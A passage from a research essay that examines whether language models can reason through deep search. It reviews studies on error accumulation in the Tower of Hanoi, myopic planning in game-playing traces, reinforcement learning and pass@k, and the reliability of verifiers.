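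That conclusion went well beyond the experiment, which scored single proposals and didn't include a search. Search is most useful when single proposals often fail. The retitled version fits the evidence much better. It claims only that depth by itself can make unaided models fail and that running code largely prevents this, and it adds that the depth of the collapse will vary from task to task.

The collapse is also consistent with the premise that γ stays above a fixed floor. A solver that guesses at random has a γ of 1/220 at every depth. If it could check each guess exactly and never repeated one at the same step, it would rebuild a 255-term circuit in about 28,000 guesses. A program can make such a check by comparing the guess with the examples. If the solver could check only the finished circuit and couldn't locate the error, it would face about 10⁵⁹⁷ combinations.

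Unlike on the circuit, a model reduced to random guessing in mathematics would almost never write a useful next step. The circuit results are therefore a worrying sign of how models behave at depth, even though they don't rule out a successful search on the circuit itself.

But the circuit is an unusually hard test, because each step requires more work than the one before. To find term 128, the model has to take all 127 earlier terms into account, whereas line 128 of a proof usually relies on just a few earlier results. The experiment therefore partly measures how models handle a growing calculation inside a single step, so we can't assume the same rate of decline in ordinary reasoning.

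### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers at Apple reported a more famous collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzles and made each kind steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg along the way. The player can move only one disk at a time and can never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

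Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. But the models' accuracy began to drop at seven or eight, and with a few more disks they never succeeded. Around the point where they failed, they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, which surprised the researchers because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

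The researchers scored whole solutions, and a whole solution can fail even if γ never falls, so the result doesn't prove, as many readers believed it did, that the models couldn't reason. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of tries. A model with a 99.3% chance of getting each move right would do about as well. It would also solve 43% of seven-disk puzzles, 3% of nine-disk puzzles and 0.1% of ten-disk puzzles. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move stayed the same throughout.

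*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found evidence of this kind of accumulation. Its version of the puzzle had ten disks with scrambled labels, so that a memorized solution wouldn't work, and the prompt gave a rule for every move. The model had to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1, whose position determines which disk to move. For example, move 12 is 1100 in binary, and the last 1 is third from the right, so the third disk moves. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that small random errors would produce. The paper concludes that accuracy falls because these errors add up, not because the models' reasoning breaks down.

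A constant error rate can't fully explain the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps, and found that accuracy per step still fell as the task went on. This was partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models think before answering reduced it. This supports the Diligent Learner's design choice of removing a failed line of reasoning from the model's input after backtracking.

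*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also points out that a small improvement in accuracy can let a model complete much longer tasks. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps.

#### Replies to the Apple researchers

In River Crossing, another of the Apple puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, that six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so the Apple researchers had marked models as failing at impossible puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper but noted that the models had already failed with three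 pairs, which need only 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write the Hanoi moves or cut their answers short to save space, but this is much less convincing. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the models had room for about 12 disks, and they failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten. Saving space might explain why a model stops early, but not why it makes an illegal move.

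In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies working together struggled with as few as four. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

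However, Gemini did very well at River Crossing once the researchers used only solvable cases. It got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. The hardest cases were four or five pairs in a boat for three, which need far fewer moves but have far fewer solutions. In River Crossing, the model had more trouble when few solutions existed than when the solution was long.

In another experiment, Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks. Several models wrote correct programs, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable success rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and they compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration. Their objection is a fair reason to forbid code when testing a model's unaided reasoning, but a poor one when testing how deep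 a tree a machine can search, because anyone building such a machine would let it run code.

### A million moves without an error

Code isn't the only remedy. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. It splits the task into single moves and gives each one to a separate agent.
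2. It collects several answers for each move and accepts the first one to get k votes ahead of the others.
3. It throws out any response that shows signs of being unreliable.

The models completed every move correctly. Cognizant (2025), whose AI lab developed MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, suggests that the earlier failures came from how the work was organized rather than how the models reason.

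Voting is extremely effective when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose a model chooses the right move 99% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, and its votes are independent. Without voting, it would have essentially no chance of getting through a million moves. If an answer must lead by k votes, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + 99ᵏ).

With k = 3, the chance of a wrong move is about one in a million, so the model would make one mistake on average over the whole puzzle. With k = 4, it would finish without a mistake about 99% of the time and need only about four votes per move.

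But the Tower of Hanoi doesn't require search. A simple rule determines every move of the shortest solution, so Lawsen gives the puzzle a branching factor of one. MAKER never has to try a promising idea, discover much later that it was wrong, and go back. Its tree is a million steps deep, but the votes are repeated attempts at the same step, not competing lines of reasoning. The result is very strong evidence that language models can carry out long chains reliably, but we learn little from it about whether they can find the right step when no rule determines it.

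Voting could make things worse on a problem that needs search. Suppose a model is trying to prove that a² + b² = 6c² has no coprime solutions, and half of its proposals are to compare sizes while only a fifth are to compare remainders, the correct plan. More votes would make the system more certain to choose the wrong plan. The Diligent Learner could still succeed with γ at 0.2, because it tries the options and a verifier determines which one worked.

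MAKER can give each move to a fresh agent because the positions of the disks contain all the information about earlier moves that the agent needs. The circuit task has no such summary, since the next step depends on all the earlier terms. Mathematics is often more like the puzzle. Someone who uses a theorem needs its statement but can ignore its proof, and Lean, the proof-checking language, shows what is left to prove after every step. A model therefore has a better chance of keeping γ from falling in mathematics if it works from short, accurate statements of what it has established.

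Isolating the steps also means that an agent, seeing only the current position, can't tell whether an earlier agent made a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, a mistake doesn't have to prevent a solution, because every legal position can still lead to one. But in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, pieces can't move backward, so a wrong move may make the puzzle unsolvable. *LEAD* (2026), which tests one-step-at-a-time solving on both puzzles, describes long reasoning as having a "no-recovery bottleneck".

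### The difficulty of measuring γ in real mathematics

Measuring γ on natural problems is much harder, and Koplow and colleagues give three reasons. First, people can divide the same solution into steps of different sizes. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², "compare remainders on division by 3" could count as one step or several. Second, a problem may have several solutions, including some that are much shallower than others or that the model already learned in training. Third, the number of possible reasoning paths can grow exponentially with depth, so estimating the chance of success may take an impractical number of samples.

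A first test would be to cut long Lean proofs off at different points, ask a model for the next step, and see whether a strong solver could finish the proof from there. A completed proof would show that the step was good. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the solver might have needed more time. The results could also be misleading if the model had seen the proof in training.

In such a test, γ might not fall with depth. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², the difficult choices come at the beginning. Once the solver has decided to compare remainders on division by 3, the rest is routine. In other proofs the hardest idea comes near the end, so an average over many proofs could hide both patterns.

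The long proofs of 2026 provide some indirect evidence. Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training. If γ had started at 0.2 and halved at every step, the 49th step alone would have taken about 10¹⁵ attempts on average, or more than 10,000 attempts for each of the roughly 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents wrote. The 166-page argument almost certainly contains more than 49 steps that build on one another, so γ can't have fallen nearly that fast on the path the agents found.

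However, this is one successful path, and the company chose which results to announce. On a problem where γ collapsed, the agents would probably have found no proof to examine.

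## Do trained models search, and does it extend what they can solve?

Even if the chance of a correct next step doesn't fall with depth, the solver still has to use what it learns from dead ends. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a model can learn where to return after a failure, and they hope that this training will let it solve problems it couldn't solve before. The evidence on both points is indirect. It comes from the trees that language models write out while playing a game, and from a long dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them succeed more often on problems they could already solve.

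### Trees rebuilt from written reasoning

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used to measure how far ahead people plan. Each pair of models played four games. Many commercial models return only summaries of their reasoning, so the researchers analyzed the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

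They collected 9,696 pieces of reasoning and had GPT-5 turn each one into a tree of the moves the player had considered. For example, "If I play here, they'll block there" becomes a node with another node below it. As a check, a person drew 140 of the trees by hand. GPT-5 got the depth right in 98.6% of these and the whole tree right in 75%, and its errors typically involved a single node.

Models that wrote larger trees won more often, but this could just mean that better models write more. The most useful comparison is therefore between runs of the same model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at medium and high reasoning effort. At high effort, the same network wrote larger trees and won more games. They treat this as causal evidence that search effort improves play. The result does show that more reasoning helps, but some of the benefit may have come from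 reading the board more carefully rather than from the larger tree.

The models' trees were shallow compared with people's. Their deepest lines averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, depending on the model, while van Opheusden and colleagues estimated 4 to 6 moves for people. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models' depth is counted from the moves they wrote down and people's is inferred from the moves they played.

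Breadth of search mattered more than depth. Once the researchers accounted for how many first moves a model considered, depth didn't help predict its win rate. But they had only 14 models, and those that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, so we can't rule out some benefit from depth.

### Deep branches that hardly affect the move

The more surprising result is that the models made little use of their deep branches. A player who looks ahead properly scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backward, assuming that each side will choose what is best for it. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth 5 points, but the opponent has a reply that cuts it to 1. Move B looks worth only 3 but stays at 3 after the opponent's best reply, so the player should choose B. A *myopic* player chooses A because it scores only the position right after its own move,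 even if it has already written out the damaging reply.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a myopic player or one using the full tree better predicted each language model's moves. The myopic player did better for every model they fitted. When only one of the two predicted the model's move, it was the myopic player 1,236 times and the full-tree player 512 times. They also tried an intermediate player that could give the deeper positions any weight from none to full, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a tree search fit people's moves better.

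A myopic player can still defend itself because the opponent's existing threats are visible on the board. The models that gave those threats more weight won more often.

The researchers then deleted parts of the written reasoning from three models and had each model choose its move again from what was left:

| Reasoning removed | Turns in which the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final statement of the decision | 0.0–2.1% |
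| The final statement and everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The final statement and the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |
| The final statement and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |

So the written reasoning does affect the choice, but almost all of the effect comes from comments about the move itself and its immediate consequences. The deletion test may understate the effect of deep search, though, because a remaining comment such as "this move is strong" may sum up the deleted analysis. The comparison of the two players doesn't have this problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

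A model may be right to ignore deep branches. Chen and colleagues suggest that its picture of the board may become less reliable with each imagined move, so relying on positions many moves ahead would do more harm than good. If so, training a model to write deeper trees won't help until it can also keep track of the board.

This is indirect evidence against the third premise, because a solver that returns from a dead end has to act on what it found there. The Diligent Learner trains on dead ends that a verifier has marked, but a model choosing a move gets no confirmation that an imagined line has failed. The models also date from 2025, and the analysis didn't include the strongest commercial ones.

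### Learning to recover from one's own mistakes

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* describes more direct evidence from Kumar and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to correct wrong solutions from a fixed collection. The model kept improving at correcting those solutions but got worse at correcting its own. This supports the Diligent Learner's design, in which the model practices on failures it produced itself.

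*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* also tested whether prompting alone can produce useful backtracking. With ordinary prompts, fewer than 0.5% of the models' solutions included an admission of error. For Llama 3.1 70B, this rose to about a quarter when the prompt included instructions to reflect and check its work. Solutions with self-corrections were more likely to be wrong, but this doesn't show that backtracking hurts, since harder problems probably cause both more errors and more self-corrections. Still, we can't count phrases like "let me reconsider" as evidence of a working search.

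### Finding the same solutions sooner

Training on search could improve a model in three ways. The model could need fewer attempts to find solutions it would have found anyway. It could find solutions it was able to write but would almost never have produced. Or it could learn new methods. People who say that training "extends reasoning" may mean any of these, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

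Researchers usually compare a trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, by *pass@k*. This is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Imagine a test with two problems, A and B:

| | Base model | Trained model |
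|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B per attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

With one attempt, the trained model is about eight times as good. But with 18 or more, the base model is ahead, because it will probably solve B eventually, while the trained model has almost stopped producing the solution. If training had taught the model to solve new problems, we would expect the trained model to stay ahead however many attempts each model got.

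Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison in mathematics, programming and problems with images. In all three areas, the trained models won with few attempts and the base models caught up or overtook them with many. In one experiment, the researchers followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

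| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled the model's accuracy and barely reduced its reach. The next 300 added about 3 points of accuracy but reduced reach by more than 4 points, so it would probably have been better to stop training early.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

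Guessing may inflate some of the base model's scores, but it doesn't explain the result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. For five of the six problems they could judge, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. The same pattern appears in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by luck.

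*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar finding on easier problems. Training fixed 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had got wrong when it always wrote its most likely next word. When the researchers let the untrained model vary its wording, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. About 24% of its attempts succeeded, so correct solutions were not rare before training. The paper also found that longer training improved reasoning modestly and formatting much more.

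The case that training makes models faster at finding solutions they could already reach is therefore very strong. This is very useful in practice, because a correct answer among 255 wrong ones is useless to someone who can't tell which it is. One long search can also take less compute than many separate attempts. According to *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, DeepSeek's R1 model did better on a small token budget by reasoning at length than by taking a vote among parallel answers, though voting did better with enough answers.

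But the loss of reach could be serious for a tree search, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem depends on the minimum chance of a correct step, not the average. If training raises the chance of a correct step from 10% to 90% on A and lowers it from 1% to 0.01% on B, the minimum falls by a factor of 100 even though the average rises sharply.

### Reaching solutions that were too rare

Training can enable a model to solve a problem that was previously out of reach, without teaching it any new kind of step. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It writes the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is nearly zero. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the long problem in 12% of attempts, and its pass@256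 rises to nearly 100%.

Mingjie Liu of NVIDIA and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can produce this kind of expansion if it runs long enough. On their account, base models catch up with trained ones mainly in fields they already know well, while in other fields a model trained for longer solves problems that the base model never solved. To keep the model exploring during a long run, they regularly reset the reference version that training keeps it close to, among other measures.

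Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested the ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 for some puzzles. Four of ProRL's authors, including Liu, also worked on this study, so it's hardly a hostile one. For the second version of the ProRL model, it found:

| Who solved the problem at least once | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
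| Only the trained model | 48 |
| Only the base model | 175 |
| Neither | 793 |

So ProRL's claim is true of some problems. The trained model solved 48 problems that its base model missed in a thousand or more attempts each, and 39 of these were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of attempts tried. But the second version lost more than three problems for each one it gained, and most of its improvement was on problems that both models could solve. On a hard graph-coloring puzzle, the base model's single-attempt accuracy was 12% and the first version's was 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

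Some of these gains and losses must be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average will miss it in about 37% of runs of that length. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain why losses were much more common. Wu and colleagues also found net losses in all the other trained models they compared, though several were only a handful of problems.

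Failing to solve a problem in any number of attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve it, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. After 16,384 failed attempts, we can be about 95% confident that the chance of success on each attempt is below 1 in 5,500. A success rate in that range is too low for most purposes, but a data center might easily run enough attempts to find a solution.

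Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, try to fix what they see as the cause. As with GRPO on the row of mazes, a problem on which every attempt fails gives training nothing to reinforce. They therefore work in three rounds:

1. Give the model 256 attempts at each problem to find out which ones it rarely or never solves.
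2. Pick 20 problems near that limit and train the model on a stronger model's solutions to them.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on a suitable range of problems, then start the next round with the improved model.

Across five small models, using about 60 borrowed solutions per model raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes their scores by 3.3 points. Even so, the effect is large for so few solutions.

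The Diligent Learner avoids the same obstacle by starting near the end of a worked example, where even a weak model sometimes succeeds. The findings of Yue and colleagues are therefore evidence against ordinary reinforcement learning and not directly against Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who also argue that ordinary reinforcement learning fails when success is too rare. But both remedies depend on existing solutions, which aren't available for a problem that nobody has solved.

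Larger models may need less help. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, trained a model with a trillion parameters to reason without human-written solutions. They used three stages of reinforcement learning, and after the first they retrained the base model on short correct solutions that the trained model had written. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call the early phase "discovery" and the later one "sharpening", and suggest that the two sides of the dispute were describing different stages of the same process. This is a counterexample to the view that training can only narrow the range of problems a model can solve. However, the untrained model rarely wrote out its steps, so some of the early gain may have come from learning to do that.

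Feedback during the attempt may help as well. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* discusses an experiment by Gehring and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write programs. When given many attempts at new problems, models that got only one try per problem in training did worse than the base model. Models that could see test results and revise their programs, even with only three tries, did better than the base model. This second kind of training is closer to search, since the model learns what to do after a failure. But with 100 attempts, the largest trained model was only about 5% ahead, and it had nearly stopped improving while the base model was still getting better.

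### Whether training creates new methods

*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* bases the more ambitious hope partly on results from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Gandhi and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on written-out searches by ordinary programs, then trained it further using its own attempts. On problems that none of those programs could solve, the model solved about 1% after imitating the programs and up to 4% after the further training.

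Going from 1% to 4% means the model could do something the programs it learned from couldn't, but this is a small effect in a small game. On Countdown as a whole, the trained model searched more efficiently than those programs, but its success rate was no higher. The paper concluded that reinforcement learning had not yet produced new search algorithms in Countdown, and left open whether the limit came from the game, the data or the scale of training.

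Most of the later studies can't settle this, because pass@k counts the problems a model solves, whatever method it uses. A model can solve a new problem with a method it already had, as in the 20-step example, or find a new method for a problem it could already solve. In the cases where Cai and colleagues clearly extended what a model could solve, the new ideas came from the stronger model. The same is true of *distillation*, in which a model trains on a stronger model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This is evidence that models can learn new methods from a stronger model, but it isn't evidence that they can invent methods themselves.

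Tang and colleagues report that their model began to check its own work and to try several lines of reasoning in parallel, though they gave it no human-written examples of either. This is better evidence that search can emerge from training, but a base model could have learned both habits from the many texts in which people describe them. Tang and colleagues say the discovery phase "unlocks dormant pathways", which suggests the model already had these abilities.

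AlphaGo Zero began with random play and found variations that professionals didn't know. Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may not go beyond their starting point in the same way. First, there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go moves, so a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Second, the model therefore has to start from what it learned from existing text, and most attempts that depart from this are nonsense, so training discourages them and makes the model less likely to find anything very different.

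The mathematical proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that AI systems can find rare solutions than that they can invent new methods. It's very hard to believe that a base model would have written the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in any feasible number of attempts. Reinforcement learning probably contributed, but better base models, tools and the cooperation of thousands of agents may have too, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that would separate their effects. If Witten is right about the Yang–Mills proof, enough skilled people could have found it with existing techniques. So the January 2025 verdict now looks too pessimistic about which problems AI systems can solve, but there is still only weak evidence that training on search creates new ways of reasoning.

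A better test would look at each step of a solution. Wu and colleagues partly did this by measuring how likely a model was to write each token of solutions by Claude Sonnet 4. On olympiad problems that only the ProRL model had solved, the base model gave each token a typical probability of about 61%, and training raised this to about 72%. Most of the text was therefore already fairly likely under the base model, and small improvements at each token add up over a long solution. But an average can hide a single crucial step. If researchers measured each step separately and found one that the base model would practically never have proposed and that no teacher had supplied, that would be much stronger evidence of a new idea.

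## Can the reasoning be checked?

Nearly all of these training methods need a way to tell which attempts succeeded. An answer key is enough for contest problems, but unsolved problems have none. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that a reliable check exists anyway. One does exist for mathematics written in Lean, but in most other fields checkers make mistakes, and a larger search gives them more chances to make one.

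### Why checking is often easier than finding

Their argument relies on NP, a class of problems from the theory of computation. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is whether some round trip through 200 cities is shorter than 10,000 kilometers, the certificate is a route. Checking the route takes about 200 additions, but finding it may take much longer. Similarly, if the question is whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a million lines, the certificate is the proof. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it the *generation-verification gap*.

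Nobody has proved that NP problems have such a gap in general. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, another of the Millennium problems, and most theorists expect that they do. Some NP problems have no large gap, because they are easy both to solve and to check. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since a search needs fast checks whether or not finding a solution is hard.

A more serious limit is that many questions have no known short certificate. A single route can prove that a short trip exists, but proving that none exists seems to require some way of ruling out every route. In chess, a plan that forces a win has to answer every reply. If the opponent has 30 replies on each of ten turns, the plan covers about 590 trillion lines, so a reader can't check it without repeating much of the search. No such certificate can show whether a drug will help a patient, because the answer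 depends on the patient's body, not on any text.

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of a teacher marking a student's work, the teacher probably already knows how to solve the problem. A referee reading a new proof doesn't have this advantage, and neither does someone checking a machine that reasons better than they do.

### A sound step may lead nowhere

A checker can test whether a step is *sound*, meaning that it follows from the earlier ones, or whether a partial chain is *completable*, meaning that it can still reach a valid solution within the length limit. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a chain correct if it is completable, but they say that their validator only has to check that each step follows logically and factually from the previous ones.

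A chain of reasoning can be sound but useless. In the proof about a² + b² = 6c², a solver could add 1 to both sides, then 2, then 3. Each line follows from the one before, so a soundness checker would accept them all. The solver could still undo the additions and complete the proof as long as enough steps remained.

Deciding whether a chain is completable can be as hard as solving the problem. A chain that contains only the problem statement is completable only if the problem has a solution of the permitted length. A fast and exact test for completability would make most of the search unnecessary. On a 20-step problem with ten options per step, the solver could test the options at each step and keep one that passes, which would take at most 200 tests instead of a search through 10²⁰ paths. Most theorists believe that no such test exists for the hardest problems in NP.

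The Diligent Learner assumes that a model can learn to identify the latest node from which a solution can still be reached. This is nearly as strong as assuming a test for whether a chain of reasoning can be completed. Someone with a perfect version of the model could test a ten-step chain by adding useless steps up to the length limit and using the model to find where to backtrack. If the model identifies step ten or later, the original chain can be completed.

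So a perfect version is probably impossible for the hardest problems. But the theorem allows a small share of mistakes, and natural problems may be much easier than the worst cases. In the maze, reaching the dead end reveals which choice was wrong. Whether failed proofs and failed business plans are equally informative is an empirical question.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) begins to test this with Pyligent, a framework that implements the Diligent Learner's conditions with current language models. Pyligent replaces the assumed validator with a separate checker for each task, and the experiments measure whether the model returns to a point from which a solution is still possible. This is the right thing to measure, because a model can easily learn to write "go back to step 6" without learning to tell whether step 6 was good.

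### What a few false acceptances do

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, which sounds very reliable. If one candidate in 100 is correct, then 10,000 candidates include 100 correct ones, which all pass, and 9,900 wrong ones, of which 99 pass. Only about half of the accepted answers are correct. In general, the share is

p / (p + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of candidates that are correct and f is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts.

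| Correct candidates | Correct among accepted, if f = 1% | Correct among accepted, if f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |

Generating more candidates doesn't improve these figures, because ten times as many candidates yield ten times as many correct and false answers alike. With enough samples, a solver that stops at the first accepted answer will almost always have one to report, but on the hardest problems that answer will usually be wrong.

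Verifier errors limit how far a machine can make up for a weak generator by building a bigger tree. If one candidate in a million is correct, being 99% sure of an accepted answer requires a verifier that accepts at most about one wrong answer in 100 million. The Diligent Learner has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 50-step search typically abandons about 200 lines of reasoning. If each of these ended in a finished but wrong solution, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong solutions would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one. The model should give up on most of them before finishing, so the real risk is lower.

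Errors also build up along a chain of reasoning. If one step in 1,000 contains an error that the verifier misses, the chance that an argument is free of errors is about 90% at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000 steps, and 1 in 22,000 at 10,000 steps. Not every error is fatal, because mathematicians can often repair a flawed step without changing the theorem, but they have to find the error before they can tell whether it is fatal.

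### Programs that pass weak tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured false acceptance in programming. It used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, each with a limited number of tests. The original tests served as the verifier, and extended versions with many more tests determined whether a program was actually correct. Models of varying ability wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

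In one task, a program had to pick out the positive numbers from a list. One model's program also turned every number into a whole number, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its passing programs were wrong. For some models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. These models can't match GPT-4o no matter how many attempts they get.

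Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4 points, submitting a program only makes sense if it has a better than 80% chance of being right. At that penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even though the attempts themselves didn't reduce the score. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. Easy tasks are usually solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go to harder tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

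Most of this effect came from tasks with poor tests, so the ceiling comes from those tests rather than from repeated sampling in general. The extended tests show that people can improve a verifier, but someone has to think of the missing cases. If the extended tests also miss some errors, the true ceiling is even lower. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong answer imposes no such ceiling. Even if it rejected nine in ten correct proofs, the search would take only about ten times as long.

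### Verifiers that discard good lines

A tree search has to judge unfinished lines of reasoning as well as finished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested trained verifiers on this task. Two 7-billion-parameter models attempted school problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. At each step, the model wrote eight continuations of every line the search was following, and the search kept those the verifier scored highest. One type of verifier estimated the chance that a line would reach the right answer, and the other predicted whether the line's steps were correct.

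The researchers compared the search with the same number of complete solutions written independently, counting a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. With a single solution, the step-checking verifier added more than 20 percentage points to the share of school problems solved. By 16 solutions, the independent attempts were solving more problems than the search.

On the competition problems, search fell much further behind. These are its gains and losses compared with independent attempts, in percentage points, for one of the two models:

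| Verifier | Solutions written | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates chance of success | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Estimates chance of success | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Predicts correct steps | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Predicts correct steps | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

The losses tended to be largest on the harder problems, the ones search is supposed to help with. We shouldn't conclude much from the difference between the verifiers, because they had different training data.

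Yu and colleagues also traced where the searches failed. They tested whether an unfinished line of reasoning could still succeed by having the model complete it several times and checking for a right answer. In 77 to 89% of failed searches guided by the first type of verifier, the model had written a line that could still succeed, but the verifier had ranked it too low to keep.

However, the comparison overstates how useful the independent attempts would be in practice, because the researchers used the known answers to identify a correct solution among the 32. The search also couldn't return to a line of reasoning it had dropped. The Diligent Learner can, so it has a chance to recover from a bad judgment. The results are strong evidence against letting a weak verifier discard lines permanently, and Yu and colleagues found that relying less on the verifier helped.

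### When a larger pool makes checking easier

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found the opposite trend. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then check its own work. For each check, the model rewrote a solution in the style of a formal proof and searched it for errors. They selected the solution with the highest average score, but if the top scores were close and the answers differed, the model compared those solutions in pairs.

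| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Best of 200 by self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 15 problems | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH, 500 problems | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math, 200 problems | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning, 140 problems | 63 | 75 | 97 |

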